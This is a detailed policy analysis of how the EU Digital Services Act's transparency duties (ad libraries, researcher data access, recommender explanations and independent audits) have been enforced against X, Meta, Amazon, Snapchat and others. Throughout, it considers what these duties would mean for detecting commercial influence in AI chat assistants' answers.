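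Timing makes a large difference to such a test, because a check of only the previous day's ads would miss any that disappear later. Mozilla and CheckFirst had looked up ten ads the day after a user saw them, and X cited their study as evidence that its library was accurate. The Commission suggests that ads may go missing later. In one of its trials, it requested a report on a large advertiser's German campaigns in May 2024 and received more than 260 ads. In June it requested the same period again, and the report was empty, although some of the ads were less than a year old and should still have been there.

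Even when X listed an ad, the entry linked to the post instead of including its content, so an advertiser could erase the content from the record by deleting the post. X replied that it had to respect advertisers' right to delete. For paid posts by creators, X offered a single 13-gigabyte file with at least 161 million entries. Every entry seemed to appear at least 57 times, which made the file too large for ordinary software to open. The interface for automated searches returned an error, even to testers who paid for a $100-a-month subscription.

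X's main legal defence was that the Commission had never issued guidance on what a "searchable" and "reliable" library was. It added that its independent auditors had found the library compliant. It also argued that the law lists what each entry must contain, not what people must be able to search by. The Commission disagreed, saying that users should be able to search by at least every item on the list, including the ad's content, the payer and the targeting. Google's library would also fail this test, because users can search it only by an advertiser's name or a web address.

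The courts may reject the Commission's decision against X. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, X.AI Holdings and two other X companies filed three challenges, which the EU's General Court registered on 16 February 2026. The official summary of one challenge, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists eight arguments. Two are that the Commission read the duties on ad libraries and public data too broadly. Several others concern procedure or whether the Commission could hold Musk's wider group of companies liable for what X did.

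The US government, which applied in September to join the case on X's side, is also mainly concerned with liability. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) accuses the Commission of exceeding its jurisdiction and looking behind the corporate structure to reach shareholders. The Commission responded that it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine after U.S. seeks to join* (2026). A ruling on liability alone could overturn part of the fine without settling what an ad library must be able to do.

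Fabbri points out that the Commission relied mostly on tests that outsiders could repeat without confidential information. Such tests work for an ad library because anyone can open it. Outsiders have no comparable way to see a hidden line in a chat assistant's operator instructions, so a case about one would depend much more on the power to demand documents.

### Scam ads and Meta's library

Meta's library did best in ÖIAT's checks, but the most serious allegation about it is that Meta deliberately removed fraudulent ads from it so that fraud would seem less common when outsiders checked. ÖIAT cites indications of this from a December 2025 Reuters investigation based on internal documents.

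Regulators normally want scam ads removed. If Meta removed them from users' feeds and the library at the same time, people were better protected, whatever the motive. The practice would be misleading if Meta concentrated on the ads that outside checkers were likely to find, because the library would then look cleaner than the feeds. Comparing the library with ads collected from users' screens could reveal such a difference, but searching the library alone could not.

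When a platform removes an ad because it seems illegal or breaks the platform's own terms, the DSA requires the ad library to withhold the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer, and to give the reasons for the removal instead. The entry should stay, so a visitor could still count the removed ads. If entries disappear, as they did for suspended accounts on X, the public loses track of the advertisers it has most reason to worry about.

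The Commission has open proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising, political content and researchers' access to data. As of April 2026 it had not established that Meta's library broke the law.

### Amazon's confidentiality argument

In 2023 Amazon tried to avoid publishing an ad library by challenging its designation as a very large service and asking the courts to suspend the duty until they had ruled. According to Prescott (2026), in *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act*, Amazon argued that a public library would expose its and its advertisers' most effective strategies to competitors, and that sellers who disliked the exposure would advertise elsewhere. It also argued that the duty violated its rights to confidentiality, to property and to conduct a business. EU law allows limits on such rights when the limits serve a general interest.

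The General Court's president granted the suspension in September 2023, and the Commission appealed. On 27 March 2024 the Court of Justice lifted it after weighing Amazon's interests against the public's. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and the company had not shown that it would have to close. Its expert had described how sellers might leave for good but had not assessed how likely this was. Amazon therefore had to publish its ads while the main case continued. The General Court dismissed that case in November 2025.

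Depending more on advertising did not help two pornography companies in court. Aylo, which runs Pornhub, argued that anti-pornography groups would use the library to identify and harass its advertisers, some of them individual performers. The Court of Justice refused to consider this argument because Aylo had not raised it in its original action. WebGroup, which runs XVideos, raised it in time and also said that its business model was based exclusively on advertising, but it lost in February 2025. The court found it speculative that anyone could identify the advertisers from the library, and noted that in any case it could weigh only harm to WebGroup itself. WebGroup had also provided no figures to show that its survival was at risk.

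After these rulings, OpenAI or another assistant provider would have difficulty getting the duty suspended by arguing that a record of its ads would reveal too much to competitors. Providers have more room to argue about how much a library must reveal about matching, such as the context hints an advertiser supplied and what the provider's software did with them. Prescott thinks a company is unlikely to escape the duty by moving its advertising into a separate service.

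### Requests for public data

An ad library shows only the ads. Researchers who want to know what appeared around the ads, or how a service treats unpaid content, need the data access provided under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

Under Article 40(12), the lighter of the two procedures, researchers ask the company directly for public data, such as posts and their like counts. Anyone can read these posts one at a time, but a study may need a million of them in a form that software can process.

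This procedure has existed since August 2023, and the best evidence about it comes from the X case, in which the European Commission interviewed many researchers and also obtained X's figures and internal instructions. Interviews alone could give too bleak a picture, because people who were refused data have more reason to complain than people who received it.

X had no form for researchers to request data until 9 November 2023. It later claimed that they could have emailed instead, but it had never told them so. Researchers could also buy access, but a plan that allowed more than 10,000 posts a month cost $5,000 a month. They halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects between April and November 2023, after X introduced its new prices. Researchers submitted 143 applications between the form's launch and the end of the year. X approved none of them before 26 January 2024, eleven weeks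 after the launch.

X still approved only roughly one application in twenty. Marsh and Seiling give an acceptance rate of 4.7% as of May 2024, which is slightly inconsistent with Fabbri's rejection rate of 95.8%. Three employees assessed the applications part-time. They rejected some researchers for being outside the EU, and others because their project was supposedly not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. X sometimes asked for more information on one point and then refused the application on another. Successful applicants received up to a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's earlier academic programme.

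The Commission rejected most of these practices in its decision but accepted the time limit on access. As Marsh and Seiling explain, researchers using this route need not belong to an institution or live in the EU, and charging them for access is unlawful, at least when there is no free alternative. A company also may not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public data with their own software). These researchers do not have to ask permission first, but the company may block them until they show that they qualify.

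The point about scraping could matter most for chat assistants. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the designation gives researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. An assistant's conversations are private, so it has little of the public content that a social network has, but anyone can ask it a question. If the law treats the replies as public data, researchers could use software to ask thousands of shopping questions and save the answers, and OpenAI could not forbid this in its terms. Otherwise, they would need OpenAI's permission or have to take a legal risk. X's challenge may lead the court to clarify how far the right extends, although X is a very different kind of service.

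### Requests for internal data

Article 40(4), the route to internal data for vetted researchers, took longer to open. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the procedure, in a delegated act under the DSA, in July 2025, and the route became fully available that October. A researcher applies to a national regulator, explaining which data the project needs, how the project concerns a systemic risk and how the data will be kept safe. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if handing the data over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative.

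X's figures cover only public data, so they don't show how well this works. The most relevant example for chat assistants is AlgorithmWatch's investigation of the AI Overviews in Google's search results. The Berlin-based non-profit is using Article 40(4) to examine whether these summaries undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine described the investigation as under way, but did not report what data Google had supplied or how long the request had taken.

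The study needs internal data because a news site can see that it has fewer visitors, but not how many people read a summary of its article and stopped there. Google may be able to compare similar searches with and without a summary. An investigation of commercial steering would need a similar comparison, between answers given with and without a commercial interest involved. It would also need more sensitive records, because a sponsor's influence on a conversation may be visible only in the text, whereas Google can count clicks without revealing what anyone said.

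AlgorithmWatch's research topic has a secure legal basis because the DSA lists media pluralism among the systemic risks. The DSA also lists consumer protection, which would probably be the best basis for studying whether an assistant favours dishwasher makers that pay its provider. The researchers would still have to persuade a regulator that the risk was systemic and that they needed the data, possibly before they had any evidence that the assistant steered users towards those makers.

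### What outsiders could see afterwards

Successful enforcement should let the public see information it could not see before, and by that standard the results so far are limited.

| | Proceedings opened | Result for the ad library | Changes due | Improvement confirmed by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | February 2024 | binding commitments, December 2025 | about February to December 2026 | none by April 2026 |
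| X | December 2023 | part of a €120 million fine, December 2025 | about mid-January 2027 | too early to test |
| Snapchat | – | no finding by April 2026 | – | substantial, in April 2026 |

X's changes are late because the fine started another procedure. The company had 90 working days to propose remedies for the library and for researchers' access (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised faster responses, a working software interface, and free and quicker access for eligible researchers. It will also let people search by an ad's content and targeting and see the results in the library itself (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action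 Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). If X keeps to the schedule, these changes will arrive almost three and a half years after the duties began to apply to it.

An independent audit will then check the changes. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged the whole plan insufficient because it considered the audit arrangements inadequate. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider.

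The case revealed a good deal that X had not chosen to disclose, including the artificial delay and how it handled researchers' applications. But people learned this through the leaked decision, and they still could not search X's ads by subject.

Despite the defects in X's library, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, used it in 2025 to examine how advertisers chose their audiences. Major brands and public and financial institutions appeared to have targeted people by political opinion, sexual orientation, religion or health, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation*. Nine organisations filed a complaint that July, five months before the fine, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk’s X hit with EU complaint over use of personal data* (2025). Researchers could discover this because X's library listed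 specific targeting terms, while Google's gave only broad categories. An audit of commercial influence may therefore benefit more from one detailed data field than from a convenient search page.

Snapchat improved its ad library in April 2026 without any finding against it, while TikTok had made no visible progress under a binding decision. The fine against X may have prompted Snapchat to act. Snapchat may equally have planned the update for a long time, and only its internal records could show which explanation is right.

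## What recommender transparency duties have revealed

A platform's recommender system selects most of the content users see that ad libraries don't cover. It can also serve a commercial interest, for instance by ranking the platform's own products first. Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA are meant to help users understand and change that ranking.

Under Article 27, a shopping site might state that it ranks dishwashers mainly by buyers' ratings, because these best predict customer satisfaction, and then by price and delivery time. If customers can sort by price instead, the site must explain this and make the option easy to reach. *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, points out that platforms need not list every parameter. A site might therefore argue that a small ranking bonus for merchants who pay a higher commission is too minor to mention,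 even if it decides which of two similar machines comes first.

Article 27 also requires only a general explanation. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the advertising rules, contrasts this duty to explain how a recommender system works overall with the duty to explain each individual ad. Under Article 27, a platform doesn't have to tell a customer why a particular dishwasher came first on a given occasion.

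On a social network, the version without profiling that Article 38 requires is often a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows.

### Stated criteria and observed feeds

*Agentic AI* (2026), citing work by Fabbri and Boratto and by Meßmer and Degeling, reports that early studies of these duties found few working options for users and large gaps between the ranking criteria platforms document and what outsiders can observe. Such a gap doesn't prove that a platform's explanation is false. If a platform says it considers "your activity", an outsider who sees only the resulting feed can't confirm or refute that.

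Comparing outputs can still reveal a commercial preference. *Agentic AI* also cites a 2021 study by Dash and colleagues, which found that Amazon's recommendations favoured its own brands over comparable products from other sellers. A general list of parameters such as price and popularity would not have revealed this.

The DSA forbids platforms to show minors ads based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which tested TikTok, found no sign of profiling in the formal ads shown to minors, but other commercial content in their feeds, including influencers' disclosed and undisclosed promotions, was closely tailored to their profiles. TikTok appeared to follow the rule for formal ads, but the legal definition of an advertisement did not cover the other promotions that its recommender system personalised. The provider of an AI assistant could similarly keep profiling out of labelled ads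 but let it influence which products the assistant's answers praise.

Experiments can measure how choosing a feed without profiling affects users. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 X users, comparing the algorithmic "For You" feed with the chronological one. According to a press release from Nature Asia, turning on "For You" shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and made traditional news outlets less prominent. The option of a feed without profiling may therefore protect people who choose it early better than those who switch later. The experiment concerned politics, and months of shopping advice may not affect people the same way.

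Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people choose feeds without profiling. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into how often users switch to one (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*), so the Commission presumably did not have a good figure either.

### A lasting choice of feed in the Netherlands

Facebook and Instagram already offered feeds without profiling in 2025, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or moved to another section. In April 2025 the Dutch digital-rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Talks with Meta failed, and Bits of Freedom sued the company in Amsterdam that September.

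Bits of Freedom (2025) attributed the design to Meta's advertising business, which benefits when users stay in the feed where Meta can show them the most ads based on their interests and behaviour. Users who chose the other feed also lost direct access to features such as Instagram's private messages.

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. It reasoned that moving between sections of an app is not a deliberate choice to return to profiling, and that having to opt out repeatedly wears people down. It ordered Meta to preserve each Dutch user's choice and to make the option easy to reach in the parts of the apps where it was hard to find. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

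Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It obtained an extension to the end of December and introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Roughly 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because of what Meta described as bugs and other technical problems.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days instead of 50. The court did not review the central finding because Meta had withdrawn its objections to it, saying it would contest the point in full proceedings. Bits of Freedom lost some smaller arguments. The judges thought Instagram users would recognise a small downward arrow as a menu, and they did not consider the missing features because Bits of Freedom had not made a specific claim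 about them.

In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version that people elsewhere in the EU still have.

Bits of Freedom could prove its case without Meta's code because anyone could close the app, reopen it and see which feed appeared. A formal audit can miss such a simple defect. YouTube's auditors at EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an effect. Instagram's old design might have passed the same test, because the option changed the feed until the user closed the app. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticises audits like EY's for overlooking how users experience the controls.

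The European Commission has not yet issued detailed guidance on how platforms should design these options. Its recent work on recommender systems focuses on the harm they may cause. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations, on Facebook and Instagram. It has also opened an investigation into risks from X's use of Grok, xAI's language model. Neither case, as described, depends on whether a platform's published list of parameters is accurate.

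### What X's ranking code revealed

X has published far more about its recommender system than Article 27 requires. Since 2023 it has voluntarily released parts of the code behind "For You", in four main stages:

| Release | What became public | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | much of the ranking process, weights for users' reactions, bonuses for paying accounts | trained models and their data |
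| September 2025 | an updated process that uses labels from Grok | ranking models, live weights, Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | a rewritten system in which a model similar to Grok predicts reactions | weights, trained model, training data |
| August 2026 | weights, filters, training code, artificial sample data | real user data, the settings that applied to each user |

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined X's September 2025 release of about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it, recording a dead end wherever working code depended on something X had left out. They found 13 dead ends, including the missing main ranking model and the missing live values of 30 weights, which were all set to zero in the published code.

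Bekavac and Mayer also had to check which code the system still used. The release contained parts of the 2023 version that the new feed no longer called, and these parts referred to 36 missing settings. Without the check, they would have reported gaps in code that X had already replaced.

Comparing the releases produced the clearest commercial finding. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by four for followers and by two for everyone else. A non-paying author's post therefore needed twice the predicted engagement to score as high with non-followers. By 2025 the working code no longer contained these explicit bonuses, but the ranking model still received the author's paid status as an input. Readers could not tell from the code whether that input raised the score, lowered it or had little effect.

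To find out, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with the paid status switched on and off. This would be a form of replay, in which an auditor reruns a recorded request with one input changed. The same test could show whether a merchant's payment affected an assistant's answer, if the auditor could find the payment among the inputs.

The published code can use Grok's judgement that a post is spam or low quality, but it doesn't include the definitions or instructions Grok received. Grok labels a post once and the system stores the result. Auditors would need that stored label to reconstruct the original decision, because running Grok on the same post again might produce a different label, even with the same instructions and trained weights. Assistants' answers can also vary between runs.

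X's January 2026 release of its algorithm disappointed researchers. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who said it gave only a pretence of transparency. X withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons" and also left out the trained model and its data.

The August release supplied the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link and −234 for reporting it to X's moderators. The system multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will react in that way, not by the number of actual likes or reports, and reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. X added this explanation to the code the next day, after some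 readers concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes.

Suppose a post about a dishwasher is scored only on likes, replies and copied links, with invented probabilities. The model predicts a 4% chance that Anna will like the post, a 1% chance that she will reply and a 0.5% chance that she will copy the link, so her score is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.17. For Ben, the chances are 20%, 0.2% and zero, so his score is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. The post scores higher for Anna, although Ben is five times as likely to like it. Someone who knew every weight but not these predictions could not tell why Anna saw the post and Ben did not.

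The predictions come from a model trained on users' past behaviour. X supplied artificial data and smaller configurations so outsiders could experiment. These can show how the ranking works, but not what the live model predicted for Anna. Some settings also depend on which experimental group a user is in.

Even incomplete code can support useful research. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and simulated how posts from the 2024 US election would spread. Because the formula adds up all predicted reactions, many quick likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. They found that this favoured posts linking to unreliable sources, which draw a larger share of their engagement from quick reactions. Changing the weights hardly helped and sometimes made matters worse, but holding back posts until the model predicted enough replies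 and quotations did help. Li and Gao did not have X's full internal records, so the result applies to their reconstruction. They could not have run such a test using only the parameters listed in a platform's terms and conditions.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite independent reviewers to compare the published code with the code X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes a January announcement in which he also promised to publish the code that recommends advertising posts. An audit of commercial influence would need that code most. According to Social Media Today, X described the August release as the code that affects a post's visibility in "For You". That description leaves it unclear whether the release includes the code that chooses ads.

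### From a ranked feed to a written answer

X's system gives each post a score, which an auditor with the right records could recalculate. An assistant's provider could likewise explain how its search step ranks dishwashers and what sets the order of the product cards. But there may be no separate score to explain why the model praises one dishwasher or leaves out repair costs.

A provider could truthfully state that its answers depend mainly on the question, the earlier conversation and the documents it retrieved, even if commercial interests had also influenced them. The statement would be more useful if the provider also had to say whether payments, commissions or its own products could affect any step, but a user still would not know whether they had affected a particular answer.

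Such statements are still worth requiring, whether under Article 27 or a rule written for assistants. If a provider declared that commissions played no part in its answers and a regulator then found a bonus for high-commission products in the retrieval code, the regulator could act on the false statement without proving that the bonus had changed anyone's answer. This works only if somebody checks the statements. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules depends heavily on the oversight bodies that apply them, and in the Dutch case a private organisation obtained the change.

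Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram can now choose an unprofiled feed and have that choice last, though nobody knows how many do. An assistant could offer a comparable setting that removed all commercial inputs. This would give users control and let researchers compare answers to the same questions with the setting on and off. The provider would have to keep everything else the same, though. The unprofiled Instagram feed came with fewer features, and if the commercial-free assistant similarly used a weaker model or an older product database, the comparison would mix the effects of commercial influence and a worse service.

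## What the yearly independent audits have found

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large service to hire auditors, who can interview its engineers, read its internal documents and request its data. People who test a feed or an ad library from outside see only what the company displays. Of all the outsiders the DSA provides for, the auditors come closest to the access needed to detect commercial steering.

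### How an audit works

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains that the service chooses and pays the auditor, and must give the auditor access to its premises and the relevant data. The auditor then assesses each of the DSA's duties separately and reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Many articles contain several duties. Article 39, which covers ad libraries, has separate rules for the search tool, the contents of each entry, and ads the service has removed.

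The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets the audit method and requires auditors to reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance. In accounting, this means a high but not absolute level of confidence, based on enough evidence to make a serious mistake unlikely. FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, describes it as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". Reasonable assurance has no numerical threshold, so two careful auditors could stop gathering evidence at different points.

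Auditors choose between two kinds of test. In a control test, they examine the company's own procedure, for instance whether an employee regularly checks that new ads reach the library. In a substantive test, they check the result, for instance by searching the library for a sample of ads.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if the service failed to meet even one duty. The service replies to the auditor's recommendations in an audit implementation report. The service has to publish the audit within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential passages.

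### Two rounds counted, a third just published

The first reports came out in November 2024 and the second a year later. The third round was out by 1 December 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced a library that lets AI assistants search the reports and cite them by page. Nobody seems to have published a count of the 2026 opinions yet. The best figures for the earlier rounds are in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG carries out some of these audits and has an interest in showing that they work, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

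| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

(An earlier article by KPMG gives 18 negative results for 2024, apparently including the two services that the later study lists without an overall opinion. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their 2025 reports when KPMG made its count.)

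Readers can learn very little from the overall opinion. If a service had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 95% chance of failing at least one and getting a negative opinion. Auditors also give overall opinions inconsistently. In 2025 X received no negative conclusions on individual duties, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating ten of them. Facebook and Instagram were also under investigation on many duties, and their auditor gave no overall opinion.

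The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is more informative, but it probably overstates the improvement because KPMG's percentages exclude cases in which an auditor declined to reach a conclusion. X's first auditor found that the company had failed to assess and reduce systemic risks properly. Its second auditor reached no conclusion on these duties, so the failures dropped out of the count even though nobody had found that X had improved.

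The results for individual duties in 2025 vary widely:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people what became of their report of illegal content (Art. 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publishing figures on content moderation (Art. 15(1)) | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Assessing systemic risks (Art. 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Labelling and explaining ads (Art. 26(1)) | 63% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
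| Explaining recommender systems (Art. 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offering a version without profiling (Art. 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Ad library: search tool (Art. 39(1)) | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Ad library: contents of entries (Art. 39(2)) | 86% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Ad library: removed ads (Art. 39(3)) | 66% | 5% | 19% | 10% |
| Giving researchers public data (Art. 40(12)) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

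The duty services failed most often was to tell people who had reported illegal content what the service had decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of audit conclusions on this duty that were negative rose from 15% in 2024 to 43%. Auditors most often declined to give a conclusion on researchers' access to public data, mainly because of the Commission's investigations.

On the duties closest to commercial influence, the auditors were much more satisfied than a court and outside testers who examined the same services. Auditors gave no service a negative conclusion on its recommender systems in the 2025 reports, which came out weeks after the Amsterdam court ruled that the design of Facebook's and Instagram's feeds broke Articles 27 and 38. Snapchat's auditor gave it no negative conclusion on any duty, but a few months later ÖIAT's testers could not find most of the ads they had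 seen on Snapchat in its ad library. Unless the library had become much worse in the meantime, the auditor either did not run such a test or did not treat the result as a failure.

### What X's auditor concluded about its ad library

X's ad library allows the closest comparison because an auditor, an academic researcher and the Commission all examined it in about the same year. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) covers the period from 24 August 2023 to 23 August 2024. FTI worked on it from March to August 2024.

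FTI gave X's search tool a positive conclusion with comments. Its testers entered an advertiser's exact account name, chose a country and a period, and received a file. They noted that a slightly wrong name returned nothing and that the tool could search only one country at a time. They also tried the interface for automated searches, which the DSA requires, and got an error message even though they had every type of account X offered. FTI wrote that it could not reach reasonable assurance on this point but was satisfied that X complied overall.

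The Commission's staff got the same error and treated it as a breach. When X cited FTI's favourable conclusion in its defence, the Commission replied that it did not have to accept an auditor's opinion and that the failed test alone indicated a violation. FTI also does not mention the built-in wait for each file.

FTI and the Commission also gave different reasons for the enormous size of X's file of paid creator posts. FTI thought X had kept old data for too long and recommended deleting some. The Commission blamed the repeated entries, so X could have followed FTI's advice and still had many duplicates.

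FTI reached a fully positive conclusion on the contents of the entries, with what it called a high level of assurance. It ran searches and checked that each result contained every item the law lists, but it does not say how many results it examined. The Commission objected that the entries linked to posts that advertisers could delete and did not reliably identify who had paid. X defended leaving out some payers' names on privacy grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the entries being complete.

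FTI's method could not detect ads missing from the library, because its testers started from entries already in it. The Paris researcher started from ads that users had seen during FTI's audit period and found only 58% of them in the library. FTI, which had far better access to X than he did, could have asked for a sample from X's delivery logs and looked for those ads in the library, but its report describes no such test.

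Some entries for removed ads in FTI's sample did not comply because they omitted which policy the ad had broken or whether it was illegal. FTI wrote that it "must find the solution non-compliant based on fact", but then gave a positive conclusion with comments. A reader who saw only the summary table would not learn that X had failed this test.

A year later, BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave no conclusion on any part of the ad library because the Commission was investigating it. The mostly favourable 2024 opinion was therefore the last audit opinion on the library before the €120 million fine.

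### An undocumented system for choosing ads

FTI's review of X's recommender systems better shows what auditors can achieve with access. FTI held workshops with X's staff and found that the system for ordering replies to a post had no option without profiling. X added one on 9 August 2024, two weeks before the audit period ended. FTI saw the option working but had no time to test it, and gave a positive conclusion with comments. It had already cut back its planned tests because the X employees it needed were not available.

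FTI also learned that X used a separate recommender system to choose ads, which X's online documentation did not mention. FTI could not establish how it worked. X argued that the rules on recommender systems might not apply to this system. FTI considered this position not unreasonable and gave no conclusion, so the audit did not examine the system with the most direct commercial purpose. An AI assistant's provider could make the same argument about the software that matches ads or products to a conversation.

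### The auditor's independence

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO after the first round. FTI was the only auditor in that round to give negative conclusions on systemic risks, and X declined to follow its recommendations on them, arguing that the Commission might interpret the duties differently. BDO belongs to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating. X could therefore expect fewer unwelcome findings from BDO. X may also have had other reasons, and the DSA does not require a service to keep its auditor. Some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors regularly so that the two don't become too close.

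Auditors must follow rules meant to protect their independence. Their fee cannot depend on the result, they cannot sell the service related consulting work in the year before or after the audit, and they cannot audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. FTI's negative conclusions show that an auditor can criticise the company that pays it. But these rules don't protect an auditor from losing next year's contract, and X's change of auditor may discourage others from being as critical. A regulator could remove this pressure by choosing the auditor itself and charging the service for the work.

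The members of the European Contact Group give a different reason for withholding conclusions. They say the Commission may hold important evidence that they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, their audits include no opinion on the duties where a regulator already suspects a problem. Three of the group's members, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so the group's advice has a wide effect.

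### Who sets the standard, and what gets tested

The DSA often doesn't specify what counts as compliance. BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting its duties and "developing benchmarks" for meeting them, and BDO then checks X against those interpretations and benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists these company-defined benchmarks among the more useful disclosures in the first reports, since outsiders can at least see which standard the company chose. Zornetta points out that financial auditors rely on standards developed over decades, while DSA auditors started with almost none. Common benchmarks may develop, but large services and their auditors will have strongly influenced them.

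When a duty is narrow, an audit can also correctly find that a service complies and still miss the problem. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight services assessed the duty to let users declare paid content, such as an influencer's product recommendation. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but all eight services passed. X's auditor, FTI, noted that X had no way of detecting undeclared paid posts. X still passed because the law requires only that users have a way to declare paid posts.

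Redactions make it hard to judge the auditors' work. The lists of evidence are blacked out in the published version of FTI's report. FTI itself received some documents with passages removed, and it wrote that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege reduced the evidence it could collect. Companies have legitimate secrets, but they should not need to redact as much for an auditor bound to confidentiality as they do for the public.

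Many auditors also checked whether a procedure existed but not what it achieved. Albert found this throughout the first-round audits of systemic risks, where auditors looked for documented processes and recommended clearer policies or more training. The duty to give vetted researchers internal data is an extreme case. In 2025, most services assessed on this duty received a positive conclusion, although no researcher had made a request during the audit period. Auditors can't test how a company handles requests it has never received, and BDO openly lists 14 duties for which it examined only the design of X's procedures. But in the summary, a positive conclusion for an unused procedure looks the same as one for a procedure that has worked many times.

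Auditors have nevertheless found problems that outsiders could hardly have discovered. According to KPMG, some auditors noticed that the figures in a service's public transparency report did not match its internal data. Zornetta takes such findings as evidence that a legal duty to publish information does not make the information reliable. The services also corrected some of what auditors criticised. In 2024, 22% of services received a negative conclusion on their ad library's search tool, and in 2025 none did. However, the auditors' standard for a good search tool was lower than the Commission's.

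ChatGPT's first audit report will probably appear around the end of 2027 or in early 2028, and its auditor would need evidence that the audits described here did not use. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how auditors could sample a service's content and assess it legally, but a sample of answers would not be enough, because a recommendation bought by a dishwasher maker can look exactly like an honest one. The auditor would also need a record of what went into each answer, including operator instructions, retrieved products and any related payments, and a way to run the same requests repeatedly without the commercial inputs. Someone other than the provider would have to decide how large a difference in the answers counts as influence. If OpenAI could define its promise that ads do not influence answers to mean that no advertising text reaches the model that writes them, an auditor might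 correctly confirm this without checking whether the product search ranks paying merchants first.

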